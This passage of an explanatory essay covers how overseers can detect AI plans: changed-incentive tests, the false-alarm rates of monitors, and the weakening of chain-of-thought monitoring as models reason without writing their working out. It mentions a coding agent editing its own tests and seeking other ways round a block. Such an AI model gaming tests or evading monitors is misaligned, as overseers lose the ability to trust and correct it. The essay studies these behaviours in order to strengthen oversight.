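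**Changed-incentive tests** are more important for a planner. Suppose a coding agent sometimes edits the tests that are supposed to check its work. The investigator could make these edits useless, tell the agent so, and see whether it still makes them. If it stops, it was probably making them for their effect. An overseer who only blocks access to the test files should then expect it to look for another way to pass. If it continues despite registering the change, the cause may be a habit that retraining could remove. The investigator could also block one harmful method and leave another open, in a setting where neither can do damage.

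A monitor could use an agent's plans to forecast its next few steps and pause it before it does something forbidden. But Chung and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead people to shut down an agent that was about to do nothing wrong. Suppose an agent is about to do something unsafe in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and the monitor detects 90% of these but also raises an alarm in 5% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm from such a monitor might justify a closer look, but not an automatic shutdown.

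Before relying on a monitor that reads a system's plans, its designers should edit a decoded plan and check that the system's behavior changes to match. A system that doesn't plan has no plan to read, so it is better to predict its behavior by running it ahead of time in an accurate simulator.

### When the reasoning isn't written down

A language model's plans are easiest to read in its written reasoning, often called the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call this safeguard promising but imperfect, because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and warn that it may be fragile.

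By late 2026 there was evidence that models were becoming harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working.

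OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes improvements in unwritten reasoning to better pretraining and some changes in network design. The researchers expect written reasoning to become less reliable for monitoring models as they become more intelligent.

Developers may be able to counteract part of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. The training improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it made unsafe responses easier to predict in other models. However, written reasoning that predicts an answer well doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it.

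A model that solves a problem without writing anything may be planning, or it may be recalling a similar solution or applying a learned procedure. As models do more of their reasoning internally, the absence of a written plan becomes weaker evidence that a model has none. Overseers will then have to rely more on the model's actions and activations, and on tests with changed incentives. But so far, methods for reading plans from a language model's activations have mostly dealt with plans a few words long.
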